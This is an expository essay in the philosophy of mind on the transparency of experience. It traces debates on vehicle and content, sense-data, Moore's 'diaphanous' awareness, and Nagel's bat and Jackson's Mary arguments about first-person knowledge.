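# The transparency of experience and the difference between first-person and third-person knowledge of the mind

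## Seeing things and representing them

The transparency of experience is a claim about what people find when they try to examine their own perceiving. Someone who looks at a tree can study its bark, its leaves and their shade of green. If that person then tries to study the seeing itself, they seem to find only the tree and its features again. In the 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Michael Tye argued from this observation that perceivers are never aware of the inner states that represent the world to them, only of what those states represent. Philosophers still disagree about whether the observation is right, and disagree more about what would follow if it were.

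In Harman (1990), Eloise sees a tree in front of her. Everyday talk runs together four things in her situation. The first is the tree, which is tall and green whether or not Eloise sees it. The second is her seeing of the tree, an episode that begins when she looks up and ends when she shuts her eyes. Philosophers call such an episode an experience, and they also use the word for hearing a bell or feeling a pain. The third is the electrical and chemical activity in her brain, which is neither tall nor green. The fourth is the way this activity represents the tree as being, which is tall, green and a short walk away.

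Philosophers disagree about whether the experience is the brain activity itself. Some think the experience is wholly inside the head, while others think it includes the tree itself.

### Vehicle and content

A representation is a state or object that presents things as being some way and that can be accurate or inaccurate. It need not have the properties it represents things as having. A map, for example, can represent a long, wet river with a dry blue line a few centimetres long. Philosophers call the thing that does the representing (here, the ink and paper) the vehicle, and they use "content" for how it represents things to be. The content is also distinct from the land itself. If a flood carries off a bridge, the map still shows the bridge and is now inaccurate.

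Confusing what something physically contains with what it represents leads to bad inferences. Dretske's *Experience as Representation*, which defends the view that experiences are wholly representational, gives an example: there are dragons in the story, and the story is in the book, so there are dragons in the book. The mistake is easy to make because the word "content" has both senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Contents of Perception* contrasts the contents of a bucket, which are physically inside it, with the contents of a newspaper, which are the information its stories convey. Most contemporary discussions of the contents of perception use the word in the newspaper sense.

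In seeing, the vehicle is something in the brain. The candidates in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include single neurons, the activity of populations of neurons, and synchronized activity. Whatever the vehicle turns out to be, it need not have the properties it represents. The brain state by which Eloise sees a branch sway need not sway, just as a police speed detector can stand still while it registers a car doing 100 miles an hour.

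Dretske also distinguishes moving, which is a property of the branch, from representing the branch as moving, which is a property of the experience. He has no idea what representing movement would look like, and suspects that it does not look like anything, just as the word "dog" has the property of meaning *dog*, but that property does not look like a dog or like the word. If he is right, a person who hopes to see their experience representing something has misunderstood what kind of thing representing is.

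A vehicle can also have content when there is nothing for it to be about. A faulty radar screen can show an aircraft approaching from the east when the sky is empty, and this doesn't mean there is a small aircraft inside the radar. Dretske treats hallucination the same way. Someone who hallucinates a pink rat is in a state that represents a pink rat, but nothing pink and rat-shaped has to exist in the room or in the head.

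### Seeing by means of representations

The claim that we see by means of representations can be true even if the similar-sounding claim that we see representations is false, and much of the debate depends on distinguishing the two.

Nobody sees their own visual cortex when they see a tree. Eloise sees the tree with her brain state roughly as she sees it with her eyes, without looking at either. Reading a map is different, because a hiker finds out where the river runs by looking at the vehicle of the representation, the ink on the map. Anyone who models vision on map reading will therefore wrongly suppose that Eloise first perceives something inner and works out from it what is in front of her.

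Tye (2007), in *Intentionalism and the Argument from No Common Content*, illustrates the contrast while explaining an idea that attracts many philosophers to direct accounts of perception. A walker who finds a deer's footprint in the snow has contact with the deer only through the footprint. Someone looking at a table needs no such intermediary and simply sees the side of the table that faces them.

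Cognitive scientists place a similar demand on theories of what neural states are about. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a good theory has to allow a brain state to represent something distant. For example, many neuroscientists want to say that activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, represents the yellow of an approaching cab. A theory on which V4 activity instead represented activity in V1, another visual area, would be wrong.

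The fact that the brain represents the tree therefore does not imply that Eloise sees only a representation. This does not refute people who believe for other reasons that she is directly aware of something inner, since they can agree that she does not see neurons.

Brain states also differ from words in how they get their meaning. People gave the word "tree" its meaning and could give it a different one, but nobody gave the events in Eloise's brain their meaning. Dretske therefore calls experiences natural representations. He concedes that a representational theory of experience, despite its successes, raises the problem of how brain events come to represent anything. The most popular research programme on that problem is teleosemantics, which ties content to biological function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, and a heart that fails to pump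 is malfunctioning. Similarly, a state whose function is to indicate one thing can misrepresent by occurring when that thing is absent. Dretske held a view of this kind and acknowledged that there was little agreement on such theories.

### What an experience is like, and who can know it

There is something it is like for Eloise to see the tree, and it differs from what it is like to hear the wind in the branches. Philosophers call what it is like for someone to have an experience its phenomenal character. The experience can be as ordinary as looking at a gray filing cabinet in the corner of an office, an example Stoljar (2004) uses in *The Argument from Diaphanousness*. Everyone can agree that this experience has some phenomenal character, but philosophers disagree about what gives it that character.

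Introspection is the way, whatever it turns out to be, that people learn about their own current experiences but not about other people's. The word suggests looking inward, but philosophers disagree about whether introspection resembles looking, so that question is best left open.

Eloise can tell that she is seeing something green without watching her own behaviour or consulting a brain scan. This is first-person access. Her doctor has third-person access, which means asking her, watching where her eyes go, or examining her brain. The difference seems deeper than one of how good a view each has, since even a perfect view of her brain would show nothing green.

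Dretske explains this with the distinction between vehicle and content. Someone who looks into a head sees only vehicles, and nobody can tell what a vehicle represents just by inspecting it. A person who knows no Chinese can see every character in a Chinese book and have no idea whether the story is about coaches turning into pumpkins. This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require private properties, which are properties of an experience that only the person having it can know.

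The comparison between the brain and a book in Chinese has an obvious weakness, because people can learn Chinese and then read the book. Many people's first reaction is that a scientist who had learned to decode the brain would still not know what it is like for Eloise to see green. Perhaps the scientist lacks only a phenomenal concept, a concept of a kind of experience that people normally acquire by having that experience. Or perhaps the scientist has missed a fact about Eloise. The distinction between vehicle and content cannot settle the matter by itself.

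### Three questions and four positions

Three questions run through the literature:

- What does introspection find when a person turns it on their own experience?
- What follows from that about the nature of perception?
- Why does a person know their own experience differently from everyone else?

Harman and Tye's answer to the first question is the transparency thesis, the thesis that introspection reveals only the things and properties an experience is of, and no feature of the experience itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Perception* (2005) splits transparency into a positive claim, that introspection reveals the mind-independent objects of experience, and a negative claim, that it reveals no features of anything else. The positive claim is close to common sense, and most of the dispute is over the negative one. For instance, a snow-covered churchyard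 looks very different to someone who takes off their glasses, yet the churchyard does not seem to have changed.

Tye, in *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism*, accepts the negative claim without qualification, but allows that people can be aware *that* they are having an experience. Harman explains the claim by contrasting experience with a painting, where a viewer can attend to the paint.

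Some philosophers call this thesis ultra-strong transparency. Strong transparency is the claim that people can attend to features of an experience, but only by attending to what the experience is of. Weak transparency is the claim that attending to an experience apart from its objects is difficult but possible. Evidence for weak transparency gives little support to an argument that depends on the ultra-strong claim.

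On the second question, four positions matter most.

- **Sense-datum theory:** Eloise is directly aware of a sense-datum, an item (on many versions a mental one) that really has the colour and shape the tree appears to have.
- **Qualia theory:** her experience has qualia, intrinsic and non-representational features of which she is directly aware, and these account for at least part of its phenomenal character.
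- **Representationalism:** what her experience represents fixes its phenomenal character.
- **Naive realism:** her seeing is a direct relation to the tree, and the tree is itself part of the experience.

The representationalist's claim needs a small qualification. *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2000) gives the example of a person signaling the word "red" by semaphore from a cliff. The signal represents red without making anything look red. Representationalists therefore add that the representation must be of the right sort, in this case visual, but they disagree about how to specify this.

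The positions explain hallucination differently. Suppose Eloise has an experience that she cannot tell from seeing the tree, on a day when there is no tree. A sense-datum theorist will say that she is aware of a green sense-datum both when she sees the tree and when she hallucinates it. A qualia theorist can say that the two experiences have the same qualia. For a representationalist, it is enough that they share a content, which is inaccurate when she hallucinates. A naive realist cannot appeal to a tree in the hallucination, and so has to treat it as a fundamentally different sort of state from seeing, however alike the two seem to Eloise. Each reply faces difficulties, and it is not obvious that introspection alone can settle which is right, since by hypothesis the two experiences seem the same to her.

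### Some misleading words

"Qualia" also has a broad use besides the narrow one just given. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, C. I. Lewis brought the term into philosophy in roughly its present sense in 1929. Many writers since have used it for phenomenal character, whatever its source. Almost everybody believes in qualia in this broad sense, and denying them seems absurd, but their existence in the narrow sense is a substantial and contested claim. Dretske instead uses the term for the qualities a perceiver is aware of, such as the green of the trees and the movement of the branches, which he takes to be ordinary physical properties.

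Philosophers also use "transparent" in other senses. According to a doctrine often associated with Descartes, the mind is transparent to itself, so nobody can be wrong about their own current mental state. The transparency thesis does not imply this, and if anything it leaves less for introspection to find. In the philosophy of language, a sentence is referentially transparent at some point if replacing a name there with another name for the same thing never changes whether the sentence is true. "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" is transparent at "Mark Twain", since the sentence stays true if we replace the name with "Samuel Clemens". "Ann believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" may not be, because Ann may never have heard of Clemens.

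"Representationalism" is the most troublesome word, since it names two opposed views. On the older view, people directly perceive only inner representations, and perceive trees indirectly if at all. The version that keeps the trees also goes by the names indirect realism and representative realism. On the newer view, which is the one philosophers usually mean when they discuss transparency, Eloise perceives the tree, and the representation is what she perceives it *with*. (Cognitive scientists have a third and looser use. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, takes representationalism to be the view that the mind is an information-using system whose capacities are representational, which leaves open what perceivers are aware of.)

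Indirect realism and newer representationalism share some ideas. Critics of indirect realism complain that sense-data would put a veil between the mind and the world. Indirect realists answer that words put no veil between speakers and the things they talk about, and newer representationalists rely on much the same comparison. William Alston, who objected to the newer theory, thought its defenders were closer in some respects to their seventeenth- and eighteenth-century predecessors than they cared to admit.

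## Ideas, Moore and sense-data, 1690–1959

### Ideas, tables and oars

In 1690 John Locke claimed that the mind has no immediate object except its own ideas. He used "idea" for whatever a person has in mind when perceiving or thinking, including both the whiteness someone sees in a snowfield and the thought of snow when there is none around. On this view, people know things only through their ideas of them. Locke himself asked how a mind that perceives only its own ideas could tell whether they agree with things. He answered that nobody can make up a simple idea, such as the idea of white, so it must come from things acting on the mind. Scholars still argue about whether he took ideas to be objects standing between the mind and the world, as many of his successors thought he did.

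In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke compared the understanding to the eye, which lets people see everything else but takes no notice of itself. He wrote that making the understanding its own object takes "art and pains", but he clearly thought it possible, since the rest of the book attempts it.

In *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, David Hume argues that we only ever have perceptions before the mind. A table seems to shrink as we walk away from it, but the real table does not change. Hume concludes that what was present to the mind was "nothing but its image". He thought that the slightest philosophy was enough to teach people this, and that it raised a serious problem. If we have only perceptions before the mind, we cannot observe a connection between them and external objects, so experience cannot settle whether such objects cause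 our perceptions.

Hume's table is a version of what philosophers now call the argument from illusion. The more familiar example is a straight oar that looks bent where it enters the water. (Hume himself thought the oar "trite". In his view it proved only that reason has to correct the senses, by allowing for things like the medium and the distance.) With its steps spelled out, the argument runs:

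1. A straight oar, half in water, looks bent to someone.
2. If something looks bent to a person, there is a bent thing of which that person is aware.
3. So this person is aware of a bent thing.
4. The oar is not bent.
5. So the bent thing of which this person is aware is not the oar.
6. People who see an oar out of water are aware of the same kind of thing as people who see one in water.
7. So even in ordinary seeing, people are not immediately aware of oars.

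The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which moves from "something looks bent" to "there is a bent thing of which I am aware". We don't normally reason like this. A house can look empty when everyone in it is asleep, and nobody infers that a passer-by is aware of some other thing that really is empty. Defenders of the premise can answer that people judge a house to be empty but simply see a bend. That seems to be a difference, but it isn't enough to establish the premise. If perceivers are in states that represent things, such a state could represent the oar as bent without anything being bent, just as a map can show a bridge that is no longer there.

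The claim that people are aware of the same kind of thing in both cases is also open to doubt. Its defenders point out that someone can draw the oar slowly out of the water without noticing a switch from one kind of object to another, but people can fail to notice real differences. Naive realists find a related argument from hallucination harder to answer.

### Reid on tables and sensations

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, replied to Hume's argument about the table in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He distinguished a table's real size from its apparent size, which depends on the angle it takes up at the eye. A table one metre wide takes up about 28 degrees from two metres away and about 14 degrees from four. Its apparent size shrinks while its real size stays the same, and one table can have both without contradiction. If Hume had not confused the two sizes,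 he would not have needed to say that something other than the table shrinks.

Reid used the same example to argue the opposite. Geometry predicts how the apparent size of a real table must change as someone walks away from it, and the prediction matches what people see. So if the table we see is the real one, we should expect it to look smaller from further away. I think this is a good reply, and it extends to the oar, since optics predicts how a straight oar will look in water. It doesn't help with hallucination, where there is no table to have an apparent size.

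Reid accepted that perceivers have sensations, and in his earlier *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) he held that people have them constantly but hardly ever attend to them. Someone who presses a hand against a table has a certain feeling and learns that the table is hard. Attending to the feeling is extremely difficult, because people use it as a sign and pass straight on to the hardness, much as readers pass from words to what they mean. People tend to notice a sensation only when it is violent. A man who runs his head hard into a pillar notices the pain in his head. If he leans his head gently on the same pillar, he will say that he feels nothing in his head, only the hardness of the stone.

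Reid therefore held both that people perceive tables and pillars directly and that they have sensations they can attend to with effort. Later writers often treated these views as opposed. His position is close to what the later debate calls weak transparency.

### Moore's argument from blue and green

By 1900 many British philosophers were idealists, who held that reality is in some sense spiritual. In *The Refutation of Idealism*, G. E. Moore (1903) attacked a principle that he thought all their arguments needed, that *esse* is *percipi*, or to be is to be perceived. He allowed that reality might be spiritual, and devoutly hoped it was, but argued that idealists had no good reason to think so if the principle was false.

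Moore starts with a sensation of blue and a sensation of green. They differ, but both are sensations, so they must also have something in common. He calls the common element consciousness, or awareness, and whatever differs between them the object of the sensation. Awareness occurs in both sensations and blue in only one, so a sensation of blue includes at least two distinct elements, awareness and blue. Anyone who thinks that for blue to exist is just for someone to sense it has confused a part with the whole. Moore thinks that once this confusion is gone, we can conceive of blue existing when nobody has a sensation of it, and he believes that it does exist then.

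Many idealists would have replied that they drew this distinction themselves, and claimed only that blue and the sensation of blue form an inseparable unity. Moore accused them of asserting the distinction and then taking it back. This seems too quick, because a dent is distinct from the metal it is in but can't exist without it, and an idealist could say that blue depends on awareness in a similar way. Moore partly conceded the point, admitting that if someone called the connection between being and being perceived self-evident, he could not refute it and could only reply that it was not evident to him.

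When Moore reprinted the paper in 1922, he called it "very confused" and said that it contained a good many downright mistakes (Demircioğlu 2019, *Varieties of Experiential Transparency*). Demircioğlu agrees that it fails as an argument against idealism.

Moore's analysis of sensation has lasted better. According to Moore, most philosophers thought of blue as a quality of the sensation of blue, just as it is a quality of a blue flower. On that theory, the sensation is another blue thing, which contains consciousness where a blue bead contains glass and a blue beard contains hair. Moore objected that this leaves out what makes it a sensation, namely that it is an awareness *of* blue. He was sure that his awareness was of blue, but he could not tell for certain by introspection whether it was also blue itself, and he saw no reason to think it was.

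Moore was not a representationalist, although an awareness that is of blue without being blue looks a lot like a vehicle that lacks the properties it represents. He took awareness to be a relation to a blue that is really there, and he compared it to knowing, which makes it hard to see how awareness could misrepresent. He thought this removed Locke's problem of getting from ideas to things, because anyone who has any sensation at all is already aware of something beyond their own ideas.

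### What Moore meant by "diaphanous"

Moore held that every sensation includes awareness, so he had to explain why so many philosophers had missed it. One reason he gave was that language has no natural way of referring to blue, green and sweet as a group except by calling them sensations. The other was that when people introspect, they can easily pick out blue, but the awareness of it seems to escape them, as if it were transparent: "we look through it and see nothing but the blue". He later says that when we try to introspect the sensation of blue, the other element "is as if it were diaphanous". People who notice only the blue will naturally conclude that blue and the sensation of blue are the same, and Moore thought that this was how idealists went wrong. He took the existence of materialists as evidence that some people miss awareness altogether.

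These passages made Moore famous as a founder of the transparency thesis. Tye has called him its father. Madden (2021), in *Reflexivity, Realism, and Consciousness*, writes that philosophers associate the 1903 paper with the claim that introspection lets people attend only to the objects of experience. According to *The Argument from Diaphanousness*, many philosophers, particularly Harman, have suggested that Moore's observation is the basis of an argument against qualia.

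But Moore did not hold the thesis. Immediately after the remark about the diaphanous element, he says that the element "can be distinguished if we look attentively enough" and if we know there is something to look for.

Demircioğlu points out that Moore's argument also needs this qualification. Moore claims that introspection supports his division of a sensation into awareness and object, and it is hard to see how it could if it could never find anything except the object. Demircioğlu therefore attributes to Moore only the claim that attending to one's awareness is difficult, not that it is impossible. Amy Kind had already read him this way in 2003. On this reading Moore accepts weak transparency and rejects both stronger versions. He treats the observation as an obstacle that explains other people's mistakes, whereas Harman and Tye treat it as evidence about what experience is like.

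Still, Moore gives little support to people who believe in qualia. The awareness he hoped to find is the same in a sensation of blue and a sensation of green, so it cannot explain how seeing blue differs from seeing green. He attributes that difference entirely to the objects. Someone could agree with Moore that awareness is barely noticeable and still think that phenomenal character depends on what people are aware of.

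Whether anyone can notice it is a separate question. Moore said that he had tried to make his reader see it and feared that he had succeeded "very ill". In 1904 a reviewer of *The Refutation of Idealism* agreed, accepting the main argument but complaining that Moore had established a common factor in sensations and said almost nothing about what it was.

Moore did better in a paper he read in December 1909. He sees one colour at one time and a different colour at another, and he is conscious of both in exactly the same sense. Since the colours differ and the consciousness does not, his consciousness of a colour must be something other than the colour. People can follow this method by comparing experiences over time instead of staring harder at one of them. But it looks more like an argument that awareness must exist than a way to observe it. A critic could accept that Moore saw something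 on both occasions but deny that the two occasions shared an ingredient.

### Living through an experience

In these early papers Moore assumed that people observe their own mental acts (seeing, judging, wanting and so on) much as they observe anything else. He wrote in 1905 that he could observe a red book and a blue book side by side, and also observe himself observing them. Martinis (2025), in *Moore on awareness, transparency, and Erlebnis*, argues that by 1910 Moore had come to think that people are directly aware of objects but *live through* their mental acts. The phrase translates the German *erleben*. Moore took the idea from a book by August Messer, a follower of the philosopher Edmund Husserl. He reviewed the book that year and thought it extraordinarily good.

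Two British colleagues had been pressing Moore in the same direction. George Stout compared being aware of an object to jumping a ditch, and being aware of a sensation to jumping a jump. A ditch is something separate from the act of jumping it, but a jump is not. Stout thought that a sensation and the awareness of it are likewise one thing. George Dawes Hicks argued that mental acts are ways in which the mind is aware of objects, and so cannot be presented to it as further objects. Hicks read his criticism of Moore to the Aristotelian Society in March 1910, with Moore present. Martinis infers from the dates that the two critics influenced Moore, which is plausible, though the evidence is circumstantial.

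On the new view, the search for awareness fails because a person is aware of their seeing by doing it, not by finding it among the things they see. If they look for it there, they will find only blue, but this doesn't show that the seeing is absent or that they are wholly unaware of it. Husserl had held a similar view, and thought that a regress would follow if the acts by which things appear had to appear as well.

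Moore still wanted a way to tell acts from objects, and by 1916 he had a test. An act exists only as long as someone is living through it, whereas an object may outlast anyone's awareness of it. Someone watching fireworks may see a spark fade, or may turn away while it is still burning. If they turn away, they notice that they have lost sight of the spark, but this is not noticing that it has gone out. Moore thought an act of judging was different, because noticing that one is no longer living through it is partly noticing that it no longer exists.

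Martinis doubts that anyone notices this. A writer may give up on a difficult passage and find the right sentence hours later, and the thought may have continued unconsciously in between. Someone who wants to adopt a cat presumably still wants to while thinking about something else. The case seems to me stronger for thoughts and desires than for seeing, which appears to stop when people shut their eyes and fall asleep. But Martinis is right that the test relies on a theory about which mental states can be unconscious. Even if people live through their acts and are presented with objects, introspection alone cannot establish that acts and objects belong to fundamentally different kinds.

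### James and Russell give up the act

William James drew the opposite conclusion from the same observation. His essay "Does 'Consciousness' Exist?" (1904) quotes Moore's lines about the diaphanous element, including the sentence about looking attentively. James thought that something so elusive was about to disappear altogether, and that philosophers should stop looking for an ingredient called consciousness because there was none.

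James proposed instead that there is one basic material, which he called pure experience, and that the same piece of it can be both physical and mental, depending on what we group it with, just as one point can lie on two lines where they cross. For example, a room in which someone sits reading may have been part of the history of the house for thirty years, but it became part of the reader's biography when the reader walked in. James thought that the reader's awareness of the room consists in how the room is connected to the rest of that biography, with no extra element needed. He reported that when he looked in himself for the activity of thinking, he found mostly his breathing.

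I don't think the failed search can decide between Moore and James. Failing to find something is evidence against it only if the search would probably have found it if it existed. If Moore was right by 1910, looking for an act among the objects of awareness would fail whether or not the act existed. But James could fairly ask what reason anyone has to believe in an act that they live through and can never find. Martinis points out that Moore had a motive for resisting James's view, because he wanted introspection to show that reality contains both mental acts and other things. If introspection finds only the objects, Moore loses that argument for dualism.

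Bertrand Russell once used an introspective argument much like Moore's, but later changed his position. He had argued that if we attend to our seeing of a patch of colour, we notice that the seeing is directed at something and the patch is not, so there must be two kinds of fact, mental and physical. In a 1913 manuscript, he explained that seeing is an act of acquaintance with an object, and that people know about their own seeing through a second act of acquaintance, which has the whole of the first act as its object.

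Madden raises two problems for this scheme. First, nothing in it guarantees that the person introspecting is the person seeing, yet people do not seem able to make a mistake about whose experience they are introspecting. Second, the scheme seems to imply that someone who introspects their seeing of a tree is aware of the tree twice, once in seeing it and once in introspecting the seeing, but nobody notices any such doubling.

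By 1919 Russell had stopped believing in an act of sensing. He thought the act was convenient for drawing diagrams but not "empirically discoverable", and he compared it to the points and instants that mathematicians find useful. Without the act there was no longer any reason to distinguish a sensation from what is sensed, and Russell moved towards a position like James's. He and Moore had begun with the same confident report of what introspection finds, but Russell later withdrew it and Moore had to reinterpret it, which casts some doubt on introspection as a method.

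### Sense-data

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad and the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price kept the distinction between awareness and its object, and took sense-data to be the objects. In *Scientific Thought* (1923), Broad defended the view that when something looks a certain way, there exists something that is that way. He asked why a round penny seen from the side looks elliptical, rather than some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before the viewer's mind. He answered that the viewer is directly aware of a sensum, an item that really is elliptical and is closely related to the penny.

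This is a better defence of premise 2 than simply calling it obvious, because it offers the elliptical item as an explanation. But there are rival explanations. Reid would have said that the penny itself has an elliptical apparent shape from that angle, and a representationalist can say that the viewer's visual state represents such a shape. Broad's question deserves an answer, but both of these accounts offer one without positing an elliptical thing.

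Price's best-known example, in *Perception* (1932), is a tomato. Someone who sees one can wonder whether it is wax or a reflection, or whether they are hallucinating. Price thought they cannot doubt that something red, round and somewhat bulging is present to them, and he called this a sense-datum. He admitted that people don't usually describe what they see this way. Martinis, drawing on work by Maja Spener, reports that Price allowed for both a casual description, in which people simply meet with ordinary things such as tomatoes, and a careful one, in which they are acquainted with a sense-datum and also accept that there is a thing to which it belongs. The careful description already includes most of Price's theory, so it cannot serve as neutral evidence for the theory.

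Price and Broad agreed with Moore that someone who attends to a sensation of blue finds something blue, but they disagreed with later defenders of transparency about what the blue thing is. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad distinguished two activities that people tend to confuse when they use the word "introspection". People *inspect* a sensum when they attend to its shape or colour. They *introspect* when they attend to the mental situation in which the sensum is an object. If this is right, someone who tries to introspect a sensation of blue but describes only blue has merely inspected a sensum. They have not yet examined their own mind, because a sensum is not a state of mind, even if it exists only when someone senses it.

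Broad's distinction limits what the observation can prove. The report "I found only the blue" can be true whether the blue belongs to a vase across the room or to a sense-datum. To reach the later thesis, philosophers have to add that the blue seems to belong to the vase, and then argue that it does.

Moore thought that sense-data could exist without anyone being aware of them, but he never settled whether a visual sense-datum could be the surface of the object seen. Snowdon, in *Sense data*, explains why this question mattered to Moore. If the sense-datum is part of the surface of an ink-pot, it is not difficult to say what people mean by "That is an ink-pot". If it is something else, Moore thought that nobody had yet given a satisfactory full account of what they mean. The argument from illusion counts against the first view, since an elliptical sense-datum cannot be the surface of a round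 penny.

### Place, Smart and the green after-image

The psychologist and philosopher U. T. Place had a different reason for rejecting sense-data. In "Is Consciousness a Brain Process?" (1956) he argued that conscious experiences might turn out to be processes in the brain. An obvious objection was that people have green experiences but there is nothing green in the brain. Place thought this objection depended on what he called the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of supposing that people who describe how things look, sound or feel to them are describing the actual properties of objects on a kind of internal cinema screen.

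Someone who stares at a bright red square for half a minute and then looks at a white wall will seem to see a greenish square there, and may report, "I have a green after-image." A sense-datum theorist argues that this person is aware of something green, that nothing on the wall or in the brain is green, and that the green thing is therefore not physical. Like the argument from illusion, this reasoning starts with the step from how something seems to the existence of a thing that is that way.

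Place rejected the step. He argued that people first learn words such as "green" for things around them, and only later apply them to their experiences. To call an after-image green is to say that one is having the sort of experience one normally has when looking at a green patch of light. The report does not imply that anything inside the person is green. Likewise, someone who says that an oar looks bent is comparing their experience to that of seeing bent things, so premise 2 loses its support.

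J. J. C. Smart developed the proposal in "Sensations and Brain Processes" (1959). On his analysis, a report of the green after-image means roughly that something is going on in me that is like what goes on when I am awake, my eyes are open, and there is something green in front of me in good light. In this paraphrase, "green" describes only the ordinary object. The paraphrase also doesn't mention an after-image, because Smart thought that there are experiences of having after-images but, strictly speaking, no after-images.

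Philosophers call the words "something is going on" topic-neutral because they leave open what sort of thing it is. Similarly, "somebody telephoned" leaves open who called, but may be true because the doctor did. A person who reports an after-image says nothing about brains and may believe that the mind is an immaterial soul, but what they report could still be a brain process.

Smart also thought that the analysis explained why philosophers struggle to say what experiences are like in themselves. If people report their experiences only by saying that one episode resembles another, they do not describe the intrinsic features of those experiences. This is similar to the transparency thesis, but it is a claim about language, so it allows that people might notice features of their experiences for which they have no words.

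The weak point of the analysis is the word "like". Any two events are alike in some way. Hearing a bell is like seeing a lime in that both are experiences, but someone who hears a bell does not thereby have a green after-image. The analysis therefore has to specify the right kind of likeness, and the natural way to do that is to say that both experiences have the same greenish feel, which brings back what Smart wanted to remove. He replied that people can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how. This does happen with faces, as when someone sees that two cousins look alike but can't say why. But they do see the noses and chins that make the cousins alike, whereas nobody who reports an after-image perceives the features of their brain that might explain its likeness to seeing green.

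Smart could answer that the brain registers the likeness, and that the person need not be aware of what it registers. His opponents thought that the person is aware of something more, and that even if the experience is a brain process, it has a further property that physics leaves out. Smart credited an objection of this kind to the philosopher Max Black, and said it was the one he was least confident of having answered.

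## Arguments for private properties of experience, 1974–1983

Smart's opponents needed an argument for their further property that would persuade someone who did not already believe in it. The most famous attempts start from a premise that nearly everyone accepts, that people know their own experiences in a way that others don't, and try to derive from it a conclusion about what exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia: The Knowledge Argument* lists Broad and B. A. Farrell among the precursors of the later debate. In 1925 Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms. The archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of a human nose, but not what it would smell like. Broad counted this against a mechanistic view of nature. In 1950 Farrell described humans who do not know what it is like for a Martian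 to use its senses, but he decided that this did not count against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Broad and Farrell drew opposite conclusions from much the same kind of ignorance, so the ignorance alone cannot settle the matter.

### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, held that an animal is conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal. He chose bats because few people doubt that they have experiences, although they find their way by sonar, which is unlike any human sense. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in their mouth. But this is imagining a human being who behaves like a bat, and Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. His argument runs roughly as follows:

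1. Bats have experiences, so there is something it is like to be a bat.
2. Only a creature that can take up a bat's point of view, or one much like it, can understand what this is like.
3. Human beings cannot take up such a point of view.
4. So human beings cannot know what it is like to be a bat.
5. There are nevertheless facts about what it is like to be a bat, and by step 2 these facts are tied to a point of view.
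6. Creatures with very different senses can all understand the same physical facts.
7. So a physical account of bats, of the kind we now have, leaves out the facts in step 5.

Step 4 is about what humans can know, and it gives little support to step 5. Dogs will never understand prime numbers, but nobody concludes that facts about prime numbers are tied to a human point of view. Nagel supported step 5 with the reverse case, in which Martians might be unable to grasp what it is like to be human and might decide that there is nothing definite to grasp. We know they would be wrong, because we know what it is like to be us.

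To support step 6, Nagel pointed out that a Martian who could not see might still understand lightning as an electrical discharge. Scientists made progress with lightning by setting aside how it looks to humans. The same method seems hopeless for the experience of seeing lightning, because how things are for the perceiver is what we want to explain. Nagel concluded only that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, not that it is false.

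The main problem with the argument is the word "fact" in step 5. Perhaps a bat and a zoologist can know the same fact about the bat's brain in two ways, one of which requires having sonar. Then only the way of understanding the fact would depend on a point of view. Nagel therefore needs a reason to think that different kinds of creature differ in which facts they can know, and not just in how they can know them. He does not need experience to have a further property or to be private. He said explicitly that by a point of view he meant a type that many individuals can share, so one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough.

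### Jackson's Mary

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) thought that Nagel had made the problem sound like one about imagination. Someone who knows several shades of blue can work out what a missing shade would look like, but bats are too unlike us for us to work out what their experiences are like in the same way. But physicalists never promised that people could imagine everything. Jackson wanted an argument that physicalism is false, and he admitted that his own conviction that nothing physical captures the smell of a rose would not persuade anyone who didn't share it.

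His first example was Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two piles every time. Fred explains that the two piles are different colours, as different to him as yellow and blue. We could learn everything about the cones in Fred's eyes and what his brain does with their signals, and still not know what the extra colour is like.

The example that became famous needs only ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room, studying the world through a black and white television. She learns everything physical there is to learn about what happens when people see tomatoes or the sky. "Physical" is meant broadly here, and covers the causes and effects of brain states as well as their chemistry. Then someone lets her out, and it seems obvious that she learns something about other people's visual experience. With every step spelled out, the argument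 is:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge of human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
3. After her release, she gains knowledge about human colour vision that she did not have before.
4. So there are facts about human colour vision that she did not know before.
5. So there are non-physical facts about human colour vision.

Step 5 follows from steps 2 and 4. A few physicalists reject the move from 1 to 2, arguing that even a complete physical science might leave out some physical facts. More often, physicalists reject the move from 3 to 4, from new knowledge to new facts.

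The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the knowledge argument explains why gaining new knowledge does not automatically mean learning a new fact. In its example, John is in Amsterdam, but he has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say that he has learned no new fact, because he already knew the same fact in another way. Similarly, Mary might have already known all about the experience of seeing red under a scientific description, and now know it in a way that requires having the experience.

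Jackson knew about cases like John's. He said that Fred knows two things that nobody else does: how his experience of the extra colour differs from his other experiences, and that he himself is having it. Jackson agreed that no amount of information could give other people the second piece of knowledge, and that physicalists need not worry about this. He thought the first was different, because the special quality of Fred's experience is a fact about that experience. This is true, but a physicalist can accept it and still deny that the scientists had missed this fact. To answer this reply, Jackson needs a further property as well as an epistemic asymmetry, because the property is what would make the fact Mary learns a new one.

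The property need not be strictly private. Jackson imagined surgeons transplanting Fred's visual system into someone else after his death, so that others would find out what the extra colour is like. Once Mary has seen red, she also knows something about the experiences of everyone who sees tomatoes.

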